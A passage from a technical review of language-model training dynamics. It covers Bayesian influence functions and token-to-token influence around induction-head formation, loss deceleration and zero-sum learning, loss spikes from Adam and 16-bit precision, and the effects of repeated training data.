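In the one-weight example with curvature 4, the distribution has variance 1/4. The two losses have slopes of 2 and 1, so their covariance is 2 × 1 × 1/4 = 0.5 and the BIF is −0.5, the same as the classical influence. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the BIF and the classical influence agree to leading order whenever the Hessian is invertible.

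Researchers sample nearby weights much as Hoogland and colleagues did to estimate the LLC, with small, noisy steps and a pull back towards the checkpoint. They record the loss on every text of interest after each step, then calculate the covariance between each pair of losses. Language models produce a separate loss for each token, so one sampling run gives the influence between every pair of tokens. Lee and colleagues used four runs of 200 steps at each Pythia checkpoint. They divided the covariances by the size of the losses' fluctuations to get correlations between −1 and 1.

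The strength of the pull also determines what the BIF measures. If the pull γ is much stronger than the curvature, the sampled weights spread equally in all directions with variance 1/γ, and

BIF(i, j) ≈ −(1/γ) ∇ℓᵢ · ∇ℓⱼ.

Apart from a constant, this is again the effect of a single training step. When the pull is weaker, the shape of the loss surface matters more.

Kreer and colleagues tested the BIF by retraining image classifiers on many random subsets of their data and comparing the actual losses with the BIF's predictions. The BIF did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to classical influence. But it did worse than EK-FAC when they fine-tuned the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling weights in language models. They also lack a principled way to choose the sampling settings.

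### Two competing solutions

Lee and colleagues base their prediction about transitions on singular learning theory, in which a Bayesian learner can switch abruptly from one solution to another. Suppose the old solution has probability p and the new one 1 − p. The law of total covariance splits the covariance into two parts:

Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = C + p(1 − p) dᵢ dⱼ.

C is the average covariance within each solution, and dᵢ is the expected loss on example i under the old solution minus its expected loss under the new one. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when one solution dominates.

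For example, the new solution might copy from context and the old one not. Let example i be a token that copying predicts correctly, such as the repeated "leys" in "Dursleys", and example j one that copying gets wrong, such as "Potter" after an earlier "Mrs Dursley". With invented values of C = 0.05, dᵢ = 1 and dⱼ = −0.5, the influence changes as follows:

| Probability of the old solution | Part from switching | Covariance | Influence of i on j |
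|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.024 | +0.026 | −0.026 (helps) |
| 0.80 | −0.080 | −0.030 | +0.030 (harms) |
| 0.50 | −0.125 | −0.075 | +0.075 (harms) |
| 0.20 | −0.080 | −0.030 | +0.030 (harms) |
| 0.05 | −0.024 | +0.026 | −0.026 (helps) |

More weight on "leys" makes the copying solution more probable, which raises the expected loss on "Potter". This effect outweighs C while p is between about 0.11 and 0.89. The sign change is temporary here because C is the same for both solutions, but it can be permanent if C differs between them.

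If both examples improve under the new solution, dᵢ dⱼ is positive, and training on one example reduces the loss on the other most during the switch. Influence should peak highest for the examples on which the two solutions differ most, so it could show what changes in a transition as well as when it happens.

The measured peaks probably do not arise this way. A network in training has one set of weights, not a probability of being at each of two solutions. The sampler also stays near a checkpoint, so it may never move between the solutions if they are far apart.

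A peak can also occur without competing solutions. In the earlier model of a circuit with two equally strong parts, the loss is (1 − s)²/2, where s is the product of their strengths. For two examples that both have this loss, the BIF is about −(1/γ) × 2s(1 − s)² when the pull is strong. The factor 2s(1 − s)² is the rate at which the loss falls, so the influence peaks during the steepest part of the drop, when both losses are most sensitive to the same weights. A peak is therefore better evidence that a transition is happening than that two solutions are competing.

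### When "dog" helps "sparrow" and when it harms it

Lee and colleagues first tested their predictions on a small network that learns the features of eight living things. The items form a hierarchy that divides first into animals and plants, then divides the animals into mammals and birds, and ends with individual species. Each input identifies one item, and the network has to produce that item's 15 features. The network is linear, with two layers and 50 hidden units, so its learning can be calculated.

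The network learns broad distinctions before narrow ones. The strength g of each distinction follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as the two-part circuit, reaching half its final value s at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/g₀ − 1),

where g₀ is its starting strength and τ sets the time scale. Broader distinctions account for more of the variation in the features, so they have a larger s and come first.

While the network learns to separate animals from plants, extra weight on "dog" helps it learn "sparrow". Later, while it learns to separate mammals from birds, extra weight on "dog" harms "sparrow". The effect of a single training step suggests why. In this network, a step on item i changes the loss on item j in proportion to

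−(rᵢ · rⱼ)(hᵢ · hⱼ),

where r is the error in an item's predicted features and h is its vector in the hidden layer.

In an example with three features (animal, mammal and bird), the network at first predicts almost nothing, so the errors are (1, 1, 0) for "dog" and (1, 0, 1) for "sparrow". Their dot product is 1. Once the network has learned what animals have in common, it predicts about (1, 0.5, 0.5) for both words. The errors are then (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), and their dot product is −0.5. The hidden vectors are still similar, so a training step that raises the mammal prediction for "dog" also raises it for "sparrow", which makes the prediction for "sparrow" worse. As the network learns to tell the two apart, the errors shrink and training on one word does less harm to the other.

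Lee and colleagues checked the BIF by training the network again without "dog" and comparing the loss on every other item throughout training. The differences followed a similar pattern to the BIF and to their calculation from the learning equations. This agreement is partly due to their choice of sampling settings, since they show the BIF with the settings that best matched the retraining. These settings generally had a strong pull and small steps, which should bring the BIF closest to a product of gradients. Damped classical influence also showed the changes over time, so the finding does not depend on the Bayesian method.

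The loss at any time reflects all earlier training, so removing "dog" throughout training cannot show which period mattered. They therefore also removed it for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a 10,000-epoch run. Removing "dog" harmed "cat" most around epoch 3,000 and helped it most around epoch 6,000, matching the extremes of the measured influence. The critical period for "sparrow" came earlier, as expected for a broader distinction. But they measured the loss only during each 100-epoch window, so the experiment does not show whether the timing had a lasting effect.

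### Repeated text and brackets in Pythia

To look for the same changes in a language model, Lee and colleagues sorted tokens from 600 short texts into classes, including parts of words, left delimiters (such as opening brackets), right delimiters and induction patterns. A token belongs to an induction pattern if the same pair of tokens occurred earlier in the text. They then averaged the influence between classes at checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model.

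The influence of induction tokens on one another starts to change around step 128 (0.27 billion training tokens), strengthens until about step 30,000, and then weakens. Lee and colleagues interpret the early change as the start of the induction circuit, but Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in Pythia only at around step 1,000. The early change could also come from learning common word pairs. A pair that repeats within a text is often common elsewhere, and Pythia's loss on text generated from word-pair statistics reached its low point by step 256.

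Pythia's checkpoints are also too sparse to time these changes well, so Lee and colleagues trained another model of the same size and saved it every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. They measured influence on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeats the first, with no tokens shared between sequences. The correlation between losses in the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply, peaked and then levelled off. The first halves showed no such change. Learning word pairs cannot explain this, because the sequences have nothing in common except that they repeat. The scores of the emerging induction heads began to rise just before the correlation did, so in this run the influence measurements confirmed the transition but did not predict it.

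Very early in training, learning to predict left delimiters helps the model predict right delimiters, and vice versa, but learning one soon starts to harm prediction of the other. This resembles the change between "dog" and "sparrow". At first the model may only need to learn that both delimiters are common, but later it has to predict which one comes next.

The broad classes hide some of this behaviour. When Lee and colleagues separated brackets by shape, opening and closing curly, square and angle brackets could come to help their counterparts of the same shape as training went on, but parentheses did not show this change. An average over a class chosen in advance can therefore misdescribe some of its members, and such classes cannot reveal a group that nobody thought to define. In a separate test, a token's 30 most influential tokens predicted its class better than chance for every class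 by the end of training. This suggests that the classes are not arbitrary, but they also used this test to choose the sampling settings for their main plots.

### Changing the data at different times

If influence depends on the stage of training, the same change to the data should have different effects at different times. Lee and colleagues tested this with a three-million-parameter transformer trained for 15,000 steps. In each run, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during one 500-step window and left the rest of training unchanged. The windows started at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000, although the paper refers to only five runs.

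Without extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000 and their score peaked at about step 9,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Extra weight in the window starting at step 2,000 hardly changed their development, though the score stayed high for longer after its peak. Extra weight in later windows sped up learning, and when the window started at step 4,000 or 5,000, the score rose rapidly while the extra weight was in place. The earliest heads formed by about step 5,000.

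In the model without extra weight, the BIF between induction tokens gave an early sign of this pattern. It fell slowly for the first 2,000 steps and then much faster, thousands of steps before the heads formed. A falling BIF means that the tokens increasingly help one another.

All these models had the same starting weights and saw the data in the same order, so initialization can't explain the differences between them. The same windows may not help or harm in another run, though the orderly progression from harm to benefit makes chance a less likely explanation. Giving extra weight to the same number of random tokens would show whether the early harm comes from repeated text or from disturbing training in general.

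In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) instead changed the weights on training tokens throughout training, using a model of the same size with two attention layers and no MLPs. They measured how strongly each token affects each attention head, again with a covariance over nearby parameter values, and used the results to select tokens linked to the induction circuit. They trained four models at each of four weights for these tokens. With a weight of zero, induction heads hardly formed. Doubling or quadrupling the weight made them form earlier and score higher. Ordinary models usually had one induction head, while those with a weight of four often had three.

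Wang and Murfet sped up the circuit's formation by adding extra weight from the first step onwards, while Lee and colleagues delayed or disrupted it by adding extra weight in the first 500 steps. The results may differ because Wang and Murfet kept the weight high through the later period, when it should help. The choice of tokens may also matter. Lee and colleagues included every repeated pair, and the model can learn many common pairs without copying. In Wang and Murfet's selection, the tokens that stood out most were rare biological terms from their second appearance onwards, where copying is much more clearly useful. Giving extra weight to only these rare tokens, and only in the first 500 steps, would separate the two explanations.

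Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters trained on ordinary text. They replaced the loss on example j in the classical formula with a measure of how much one attention head promotes the correct copied token. They then deleted or duplicated the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, around the time induction heads normally form. Deleting these samples delayed the heads and duplicating them sped the heads up, while doing the same to random samples had little effect. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and meaningless repeated strings.

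They used EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian. EK-FAC builds its estimate from averages of squared quantities, so the estimate cannot have negative curvature. Classical influence can therefore still be useful for choosing data at intermediate checkpoints, despite its theoretical problems there.

They also found influential samples spread evenly across training. Samples from steps 1,000–1,100, 1,300–1,400 and 1,900–2,000 all worked when they replaced influential samples in steps 1,400–1,500. Pythia's training text arrives in shuffled order, so useful samples should occur everywhere. Timing could still matter, because the replacement experiment varied where the text came from but not when the model trained on it. Lee and colleagues instead varied when they gave such text extra weight. Both results are possible if the useful text stays much the same while the model's response to it changes.

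### Adding up influence over training

Some attribution methods, such as TracIn, add up an example's estimated effects at many checkpoints. This accounts for training's path, but effects with opposite signs can cancel. If "dog" lowers the loss on "sparrow" by 0.3 early on and raises it by 0.3 later, its total is zero, as if it had never had any effect. The total can still correctly measure the cumulative effect, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, but it cannot show that "dog" mattered at two stages.

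Other studies of whole training runs also find that the influence of training data depends on the stage of training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2025) reports that data seen early and late in training affects the final model more than data seen in between. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measures how strongly examples move a model towards its final weights. Across 18 Pythia variants, the most influential kinds of text shifted in consistent ways during training. Neither measure isolates a particular circuit, so these shifts need not coincide with transitions.

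The relevant quantity for choosing training data is the effect an example would have next. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to show it now. By the time the toy network starts to separate mammals from birds, "dog" has already helped with "sparrow", and giving "dog" more weight at that point would do harm.

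## Why does improvement slow abruptly, and how does model size matter?

When training on one example worsens the predictions for another, the harm cancels part of the benefit. If this happens across much of the training text, the average loss falls slowly even while the losses on single tokens change a lot. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as the explanation for an early slowdown in pretraining called loss deceleration. The paper's measurements of the slowdown are convincing, but it is less clear that cancellation causes it. Larger models have a lower loss when the slowdown begins, and they improve faster after it.

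### A bend between two straight lines

Mircea and colleagues trained six models with 14 to 472 million parameters on web text, for 262,144 steps of about half a million tokens each. They also used the loss curves of two OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. With loss and steps both on logarithmic axes, each curve looks like two nearly straight lines, the second much flatter than the first.

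A straight line on these axes is a power law. If its slope has magnitude r, doubling the number of steps multiplies the loss by 2^(−r). To find where the lines meet, Mircea and colleagues fitted

L(t) = b t^(−c) [1 + (t/t_d)^(1/f)]^(f(c − r)),

where c is the slope before the break, r is the slope after it, t_d is the break step, and f sets how gradual the change is. The break loss, L_d = b t_d^(−c), is the loss at which the two straight lines cross. Well after the break, the loss at step T is approximately

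L(T) ≈ L_d (t_d/T)^r,

which is typically within 1% of the measured final loss.

| Model | Break loss (nats) | Break step | Slope before | Slope after | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 4.05 | 5,900 | 0.17 | 0.013 | 3.88 |
| 78M | 3.38 | 5,900 | 0.21 | 0.020 | 3.15 |
| 472M | 3.16 | 4,600 | 0.23 | 0.035 | 2.80 |
| OLMo 1B | 2.86 | 3,700 | 0.27 | 0.034 | 2.40 |
| OLMo 7B | 2.64 | 4,600 | 0.28 | 0.053 | 2.03 |

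In the smallest model, doubling the number of steps lowers the loss by about 11% before the break and by 0.9% after it. In the largest, the figures are 18% and 3.6%.

The fitted value of f measures how abrupt the slowdown is. In the formula, the slope completes the middle 80% of its change while the number of steps grows by a factor of 81^f. This factor is 2.4 for the 14-million-parameter model, 5.5 for the 472-million-parameter model and 28 for both OLMo models. In OLMo 1B, the change stretches from about step 700 to step 20,000, so it is gradual rather than abrupt. Size may not be the only reason the OLMo models change more gradually, because their runs also differ from the others in batch size and learning-rate schedule.

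The fit assumes that the loss could eventually reach zero, although real text is never fully predictable. A power law that approaches a positive floor also flattens on logarithmic axes, but far too gradually to produce the break on its own. With an exponent of 1/3, close to what Liu and colleagues found for Pythia, the same part of the change would take a factor of 81³, or about 530,000.

### How much of the improvement cancels out

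To measure cancellation, Mircea and colleagues recorded the change Δℓᵢ in the loss on each of N validation tokens between step t and step 2t. They define destructive interference as

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|.

D is 0 if every token's loss moves in the same direction and 1 if the changes cancel completely. The average size of the changes is M = (1/N) Σ |Δℓᵢ|, and it follows that

|ΔL| = M(1 − D).

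Suppose the losses on four tokens change by −1, −1, +0.9 and +0.9 nats. The changes add up to −0.2 and their absolute values to 3.8, so D is 1 − 0.2/3.8, or about 0.95, and M is 3.8/4, or 0.95. The average loss falls by 0.05 nats. If all four changes had been decreases of the same sizes, it would have fallen by 0.95 nats.

During the slowdown, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 while M fell from 0.75 to 0.5. The improvement per doubling of steps, M × (1 − D), therefore fell 15-fold, from 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 nats to 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 nats. The change in D accounts for a factor of 10 and the change in M for a factor of 1.5. Mircea and colleagues conclude that cancellation is the main reason for the slowdown. They call this state zero-sum learning because the model can hardly improve on some tokens without getting worse on others.

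Averaged over all tokens, the improvements shrank from 0.56 to 0.26 nats, while the deteriorations grew only from 0.19 to 0.24. The net gain therefore fell by 0.35 nats, of which 0.30 came from smaller improvements and 0.05 from larger deteriorations. D rose mostly because the improvements shrank to almost the size of the existing deteriorations.

The slowdown can also cause D to rise. Suppose training noise raises the loss on half the tokens by 0.4 nats and lowers it on the other half by 0.4, while general learning lowers the loss on every token by 0.2. D is then 0.5. If general learning slows to 0.02 nats for any reason, D rises to 0.95 even though the noise hasn't changed. The identity |ΔL| = M(1 − D) holds in this case too, so it cannot show whether cancellation caused the slowdown.

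Some of the measured cancellation seems to be temporary fluctuation of this kind. When Mircea and colleagues left more steps between the two measurements, D fell, as expected if brief fluctuations average out while lasting improvements add up. Measured over a single step, D on held-out text approached its maximum well before the slowdown.

### Whether opposed gradients cause the slowdown

Gradients might provide better evidence, since they determine how the weights change. For each weight, Mircea and colleagues computed the same kind of interference among the gradients from different tokens. Computing exact gradients for every token takes a lot of computation, so they mostly used an approximation, which they checked against exact values in models of up to 144 million parameters. The average interference across weights was already high at the start of training and peaked around the break.

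They also tested whether this opposition could explain the cancellation in the losses. After the break, the product of a token's gradient and the weight update correlated almost perfectly with the actual change in that token's loss over one step. They then separated the effect of opposition among token gradients from the effect of how the update lined up with those gradients. The opposition accounted for most of the cancellation.

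These tests make some other explanations less likely. One is that updates overshoot for some tokens but not others, which would require the loss surface to curve strongly along the update direction. In these models, that curvature peaked before the break and was already falling when the slowdown came.

But gradients also oppose each other when a model has learned all it can from a context. Suppose the next token is A in 60% of cases and B in 40%, and let p be the model's probability for A. The gradient with respect to A's logit is p − 1 when A comes next and p when B does. Interference between these gradients is 0.14 at p = 0.1. It rises to 0.8 at p = 0.5 and to 1 at p = 0.6, where the prediction matches A's true frequency. The gradients then cancel completely because no change to p would lower the average loss.

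Opposed gradients are therefore weak evidence that training has gone wrong, although Mircea and colleagues call these dynamics "degenerate". But uncertainty in the text cannot explain all of the opposition, because larger models reach a lower loss on the same text. A small model must face some conflicts that a larger one can avoid, perhaps because it uses the same weights for contexts that the larger model can tell apart.

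Changing the optimizer is closer to an intervention. When a 144-million-parameter model was trained with AdamW, the usual optimizer, the break came at step 5,650 and the slope after it was 0.043. AdEMAMix, which also keeps a much longer average of past gradients, hardly moved the break but raised the slope after it to 0.050 and usually lowered D after the break. With a third optimizer, Muon, D rose much earlier and the break also came much earlier, at step 1,569.

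Cancellation and slowdown moved together in these runs, which is unsurprising given the identity that links them. AdEMAMix could also lower D simply by reducing noise in the updates. A stronger test would be to remove only the conflicting parts of the token gradients, keep the update size unchanged, and check whether the break moves or disappears. *Language Model Scaling Laws and Zero-Sum Learning* (Mircea, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, presents the idea as a hypothesis, which still seems the right description.

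### Where larger models gain their advantage

Among the six models that Mircea and colleagues trained, most of the larger models' final advantage was already present at the break. The smallest and largest models differed by 0.89 nats in loss at the break and by 1.08 nats in final loss.

They trace this lead back to the first few steps. The gap was already 1.40 nats at step 32, which they attribute to larger gradients in the larger models, and had narrowed to 0.92 nats by step 4,096. The early and later gaps may have different causes. At step 32, a large model may just be ahead in learning which words are common, which a small model soon learns too.

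After the break, larger models improved faster and had less cancellation between tokens, even though their tokens' gradients opposed each other more strongly when averaged over all weights. Mircea and colleagues suggest that this average hides how larger models have more weights on which the tokens' gradients partly align, and so more ways to improve on many tokens at once. The distribution of interference across weights fits this explanation, but they did not test whether those weights cause the faster improvement.

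The break also affects how well a given loss predicts other abilities. When OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B had the same loss but only the 1B model was past its break, the 1B model typically did better on several standard tasks. Mircea and colleagues suggest that improvements after the break do more for general ability. But the smaller model needs much more training to reach the same loss, and that extra training could improve its performance on the tasks in ways the average loss does not reflect.

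### A switch in which models improve fastest

Olsson and colleagues also compared how fast the loss fell in models of different sizes, measured against the logarithm of training tokens. The models' ranking by this slope switched at about the time induction heads formed.

They describe the effect of model size inconsistently. They first write that small models improve more slowly than large ones before the transition and faster after it. They then say it is unsurprising that small models learn more quickly early in training, which implies the reverse.

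Mircea and colleagues' results support the second version. The gap between the smallest and largest of their six models narrowed from 1.40 to 0.92 nats between steps 32 and 4,096, so the smallest must have improved faster over that period. By step 8,192 the gap had widened to 0.96 nats.

Their fitted curves show the change around the break more clearly. Multiplying the slope by the break loss gives the fall in nats each time the number of steps grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7:

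| Model | Just before the break | Just after the break |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 78M | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 472M | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.74 | 0.14 |

These values describe the two straight lines, so they exaggerate how suddenly the OLMo models slowed. Just before the break, all the models improved at similar rates. Afterwards, the largest improved almost three times as fast as the smallest. Small models therefore probably improve faster early on and large ones later, but these numbers do not show that this switch happens exactly when induction heads form.

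### Whether the slowdown follows the induction bump

Every bump ends in a slowdown, so the break could be the end of the induction bump. In the six smaller models, the break came after 2.3 to 3 billion tokens, within the range where Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing runs with different batch sizes. When Mircea and colleagues changed the batch size of their 144-million-parameter model, the break stayed within about 1,100 steps but moved a long way in tokens:

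| Tokens per step | Break step | Tokens before the break | Predicted onset of induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 6,000 | 3 billion | 0.4 billion tokens |
| 1 million | 5,120 | 5 billion | 0.6 billion tokens |
| 4 million | 4,893 | 20 billion | 1.5 billion tokens |

The last column shows the onset predicted by the formula from Aoyama and colleagues, assuming sequences of 1,024 tokens. The predicted onset is well before the break in all three runs. This prediction may be too early, because the learning rate was still rising for the first 2,000 steps. But the small models of Olsson and colleagues were also trained on about a million tokens per step, and their induction heads formed after 1 to 3 billion tokens, while the break at that batch size came at 5 billion.

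The evidence from OLMo 1B is less precise. Its break came after roughly 7 to 15 billion tokens, depending on whether a training step contained two or four million tokens, which differed between releases. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* places the formation of induction heads in one release between 2 and 23 billion tokens, depending on how many heads must pass its strict threshold. The study examined only three checkpoints from that period, at 2, 10 and 23 billion tokens, so it cannot show whether the heads formed before or after the break.

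The break probably comes after induction heads begin to form, but none of these studies tests whether the two are causally linked. Mircea and colleagues did not measure induction heads, and even their smallest model has four layers, enough to form them. A simple test would be to train a one-layer model in the same way. If its improvement slowed just as sharply at around the same step, the end of the induction bump could not generally explain the break. The optimizer seems to matter too, given the effect of Muon and the fact that the break comes at a similar step across batch sizes.

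### Why the benefit of context hardly depends on size

After the transition, larger models predict better than small ones but have nearly the same in-context learning score, about −0.4 nats. Olsson and colleagues checked whether this depended on using the 50th and 500th tokens to compute the score by comparing the loss at various positions with the loss at the last token (8,192). The models still differed only slightly, and from some starting positions the small models' loss fell slightly more. Around the 100th token, small models seem to pick up information that large models already extracted from the first few tokens.

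The score is the difference between two losses, so it stays the same when both fall equally. If a small model has losses of 3.5 nats at token 50 and 3.1 at token 500, and a large one has 2.5 and 2.1, both score −0.4, even though the large model's loss is one nat lower at each position. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the same gain is harder to achieve from a lower starting loss, because the model already makes the easier predictions well. This makes the equal scores less puzzling, but it does not explain why the two effects balance so closely.

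The score also hardly changes later in training, so later improvement must be about as large at token 50 as at token 500. This improvement therefore probably comes mostly from knowledge that helps at both positions, rather than from better use of the text between them.

The heads that perform induction can change while the score stays constant. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* examined three models with about a billion active parameters. Of all the heads in either the first set to pass the induction test or the final set, only about a third were in both. In two of the models, some of the strongest early heads later lost the induction pattern while other heads acquired it. In the third, OLMo 1B, heads joined the set but none left.

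Models may still get better at using distant context after the slowdown. Mircea and colleagues found that models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens had a slightly lower training loss than models trained on sequences of 1,024, but only after the slowdown. The advantage disappeared when they tested both on 1,024 tokens, so it came from predictions late in the longer sequences. The in-context learning score doesn't measure loss beyond token 500, so it wouldn't reflect such a change.

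## When does a loss really rise, and what does the rise mean?

A rising loss can mean that training has become unstable, that the model is memorising repeated text, or that it has replaced one way of solving a task with another. The quickest way to tell these apart is to check which loss rises.

| Cause | Average loss on training batches | Loss on held-out text | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|---|
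| Unstable training | Rises | Rises | One step to a few hundred, unless the run fails |
| Memorising repeated text | Falls, mostly on the repeated part | Rises or levels off | A large part of training |
| Replacing a solution | Falls | Falls, but a narrower test gets worse | A large part of training |

### Steps that overshoot

Gradient flow never raises the loss it follows, but gradient descent can because its steps are finite. On a quadratic loss with curvature h, gradient descent with learning rate η overshoots the minimum by more at each step once h exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.1, this threshold is 20. At h = 19, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.9, so the loss falls by 19%. At h = 21, the factor is −1.1, and the loss rises by 21%.

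Networks tend to approach this threshold by themselves. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues described this for gradient descent on the whole training set in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). The largest curvature increases during training until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there while the loss oscillates, as in the image transformer of Cohen, Damian and colleagues. The oscillations would grow forever if the curvature were fixed, but in a network, large oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions.

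*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) demonstrates this escape with the loss (1 − ab)²/2, used earlier to model a two-part circuit. Every point with ab = 1 is a perfect solution, and the curvature there is a² + b². This is 4.25 at a = 2 and b = 0.5, but 2 at a = b = 1. With η = 0.95, the stability threshold is 2.11, so only the flattest solutions are stable. When training started from a steeper point, the loss rose tenfold within two steps, and training then settled where the curvature was 2.01. It is still unknown whether spikes in large pretraining runs work this way.

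### How Adam can cause a spike

Adam divides each weight's step by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient g²:

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

The constant β₂ determines how long the average remembers. An old gradient loses half its weight after about 693 steps if β₂ is 0.999, and after about 14 if it is 0.95. Adam also averages the gradients themselves, with a constant β₁. For a single weight with curvature h, training becomes unstable when approximately

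h/√v > (2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁).

With the usual β₁ of 0.9, the right side is 38/η. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained on a quadratic loss with curvature 1. The loss spiked whenever η/√v reached about 38, as the formula predicts.

As training succeeds, gradients shrink, so v shrinks and the effective step size grows until it crosses the threshold. The weights then start to overshoot and the gradients grow again. Larger gradients should raise v and reduce the step size, but v still depends mostly on its past values and keeps decaying. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the step size crossed the threshold at step 782, but v did not start to rise until step 845, and the loss recovered only after that. With β₂ = 0.5 and β₁ = 0.6, v responded quickly enough to leave only small oscillations. A spike can occur even in a bowl with constant curvature,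 so it does not require the loss surface to become more sharply curved.

Bai and colleagues also trained a language model with 187 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. Its loss spiked several times with β₂ = 0.999 and less often with lower values. In a smaller transformer, all seven spikes came when the rescaled curvature along the gradient stayed above 2/η for three consecutive steps. Their test for a given step also uses the step after it, so it is better at identifying spikes than at predicting them. They acknowledge that the shape of the loss surface probably contributes in large models, and that tracking curvature far beyond 200 million parameters currently takes too much compute.

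*Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) also reports that spikes in real models occur at larger values of β₂. A sudden change in training settings can also make v lag behind the gradients. *COPUS* (2026) attributes some of its spikes to increases in batch size, which came with a higher learning rate while v still reflected the old gradients. But this lag is probably not the only cause of spikes. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports more early spikes with a shorter warm-up or a higher peak learning rate, including with the Muon optimizer.

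### Spikes in long training runs

Engineers often respond to a spike by returning to an earlier checkpoint and skipping the data that seemed to cause it. According to *COPUS*, the team training Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model did this for roughly 20 spikes. Later experiments suggest that unusual text plays a smaller role in causing spikes than this remedy implies.

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, deliberately caused spikes by training models with high learning rates. Skipping the batches that triggered them only postponed the next spike. Ignoring even the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss hid the spikes but made the model learn less well. These runs used β₂ = 0.95, so spikes can occur even when the optimiser has a short memory. Adding learned scaling factors to the normalisation layers removed most of the brief spikes. *Simulating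 Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) similarly finds that removing outlier data only partly solves the problem, and that loss can spike even in linear regression.

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, some models trained normally for a long time before their loss rose and never recovered. Their output logits had drifted far from zero. In exact arithmetic a shared drift would be harmless, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But near 100, the 16-bit number format common in training can represent only multiples of 0.5, so logits of 100.0 and 100.2 become equal, although the second token should be 22% more probable. Lowering the precision of the output layer made the failure come earlier, and computing that layer with 32 bits prevented the failure in the runs tested. It is less clear how often this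 happens at ordinary learning rates.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, gives an unusually detailed record of spikes in ordinary pretraining. It defines a spike as a loss more than five typical fluctuations above the recent median. In the first phase of training, the largest model, with 375 billion parameters, had 83 spikes on the training path that led to the final model and 184 on branches that engineers discarded. Half of the 83 lasted four steps or fewer. On one discarded branch, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. Gradient size gave almost no warning, since it was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike, when the spike may already have begun.

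Neither the data nor model size alone explains this record. The 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models were trained on the same batches at every step, but engineers had to restore the smaller one to an earlier checkpoint more than three times as often.

Reruns of the largest model suggest the same thing. After a spike near step 199,555, the team restarted from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked almost immediately. When they restarted from step 196,000, training passed the same point without a spike, though more spikes followed a few hundred steps later. If this rerun used the same batches, the state of the weights and optimizer must have mattered as well as the data.

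### Telling a spike from a new circuit

The unexplained spike that Olsson and colleagues list occurred in their six-layer model with MLPs. Their models never saw the same training data twice, which makes memorisation an unlikely cause. Four kinds of evidence could show whether such a rise comes from instability or from learning:

- **Head scores.** When an induction head forms, its prefix-matching score rises and usually stays high for some time. A spike need not leave any lasting change in the scores.
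- **Losses on single tokens.** Copying lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others, as with "leys" and "Potter". Instability should make predictions worse across many unrelated kinds of text.
- **Recovery.** After a brief spike, the loss returns to roughly its earlier trend. After a useful circuit forms, the loss stays below that trend.
- **Reruns.** A circuit should appear at a similar stage with other random seeds. A spike may disappear with a lower learning rate or a restart from a much earlier checkpoint.

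The restarts near step 199,500 show why the choice of rerun matters. If a spike recurs when training restarts from the nearest checkpoint, that checkpoint may only have been close to instability already. Recovery does not settle what the spike meant either, because the weights may end up somewhere new. Bai and colleagues distinguish neutral, benign, malignant and catastrophic spikes, and suggest that some mark a move between regions of the loss surface.

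A sudden drop on a benchmark is not enough to show that the loss spiked. In *K2-Horizon*, the 3.7-billion-parameter model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by about 28 percentage points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next, with no spike in the loss.

### Memorising repeated text

A model can also get worse on new text while the optimizer works as intended, if the training data repeats the same documents. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models of various sizes on 100 billion tokens each. Part of the training data was new text, and the rest was a small set of documents repeated many times. They measured the loss on separate text with no repeated documents.

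When repeated text made up 90% of training and the model saw it between 100 and 10,000 times, the test loss fell, rose in the middle of training and fell again. At 50%, the loss went through a long plateau instead of rising. At 10%, repetition mainly made the final loss worse. A model with 800 million parameters that saw 0.1% of its data 100 times performed about as well as a model half its size, even though 90% of its training text was new.

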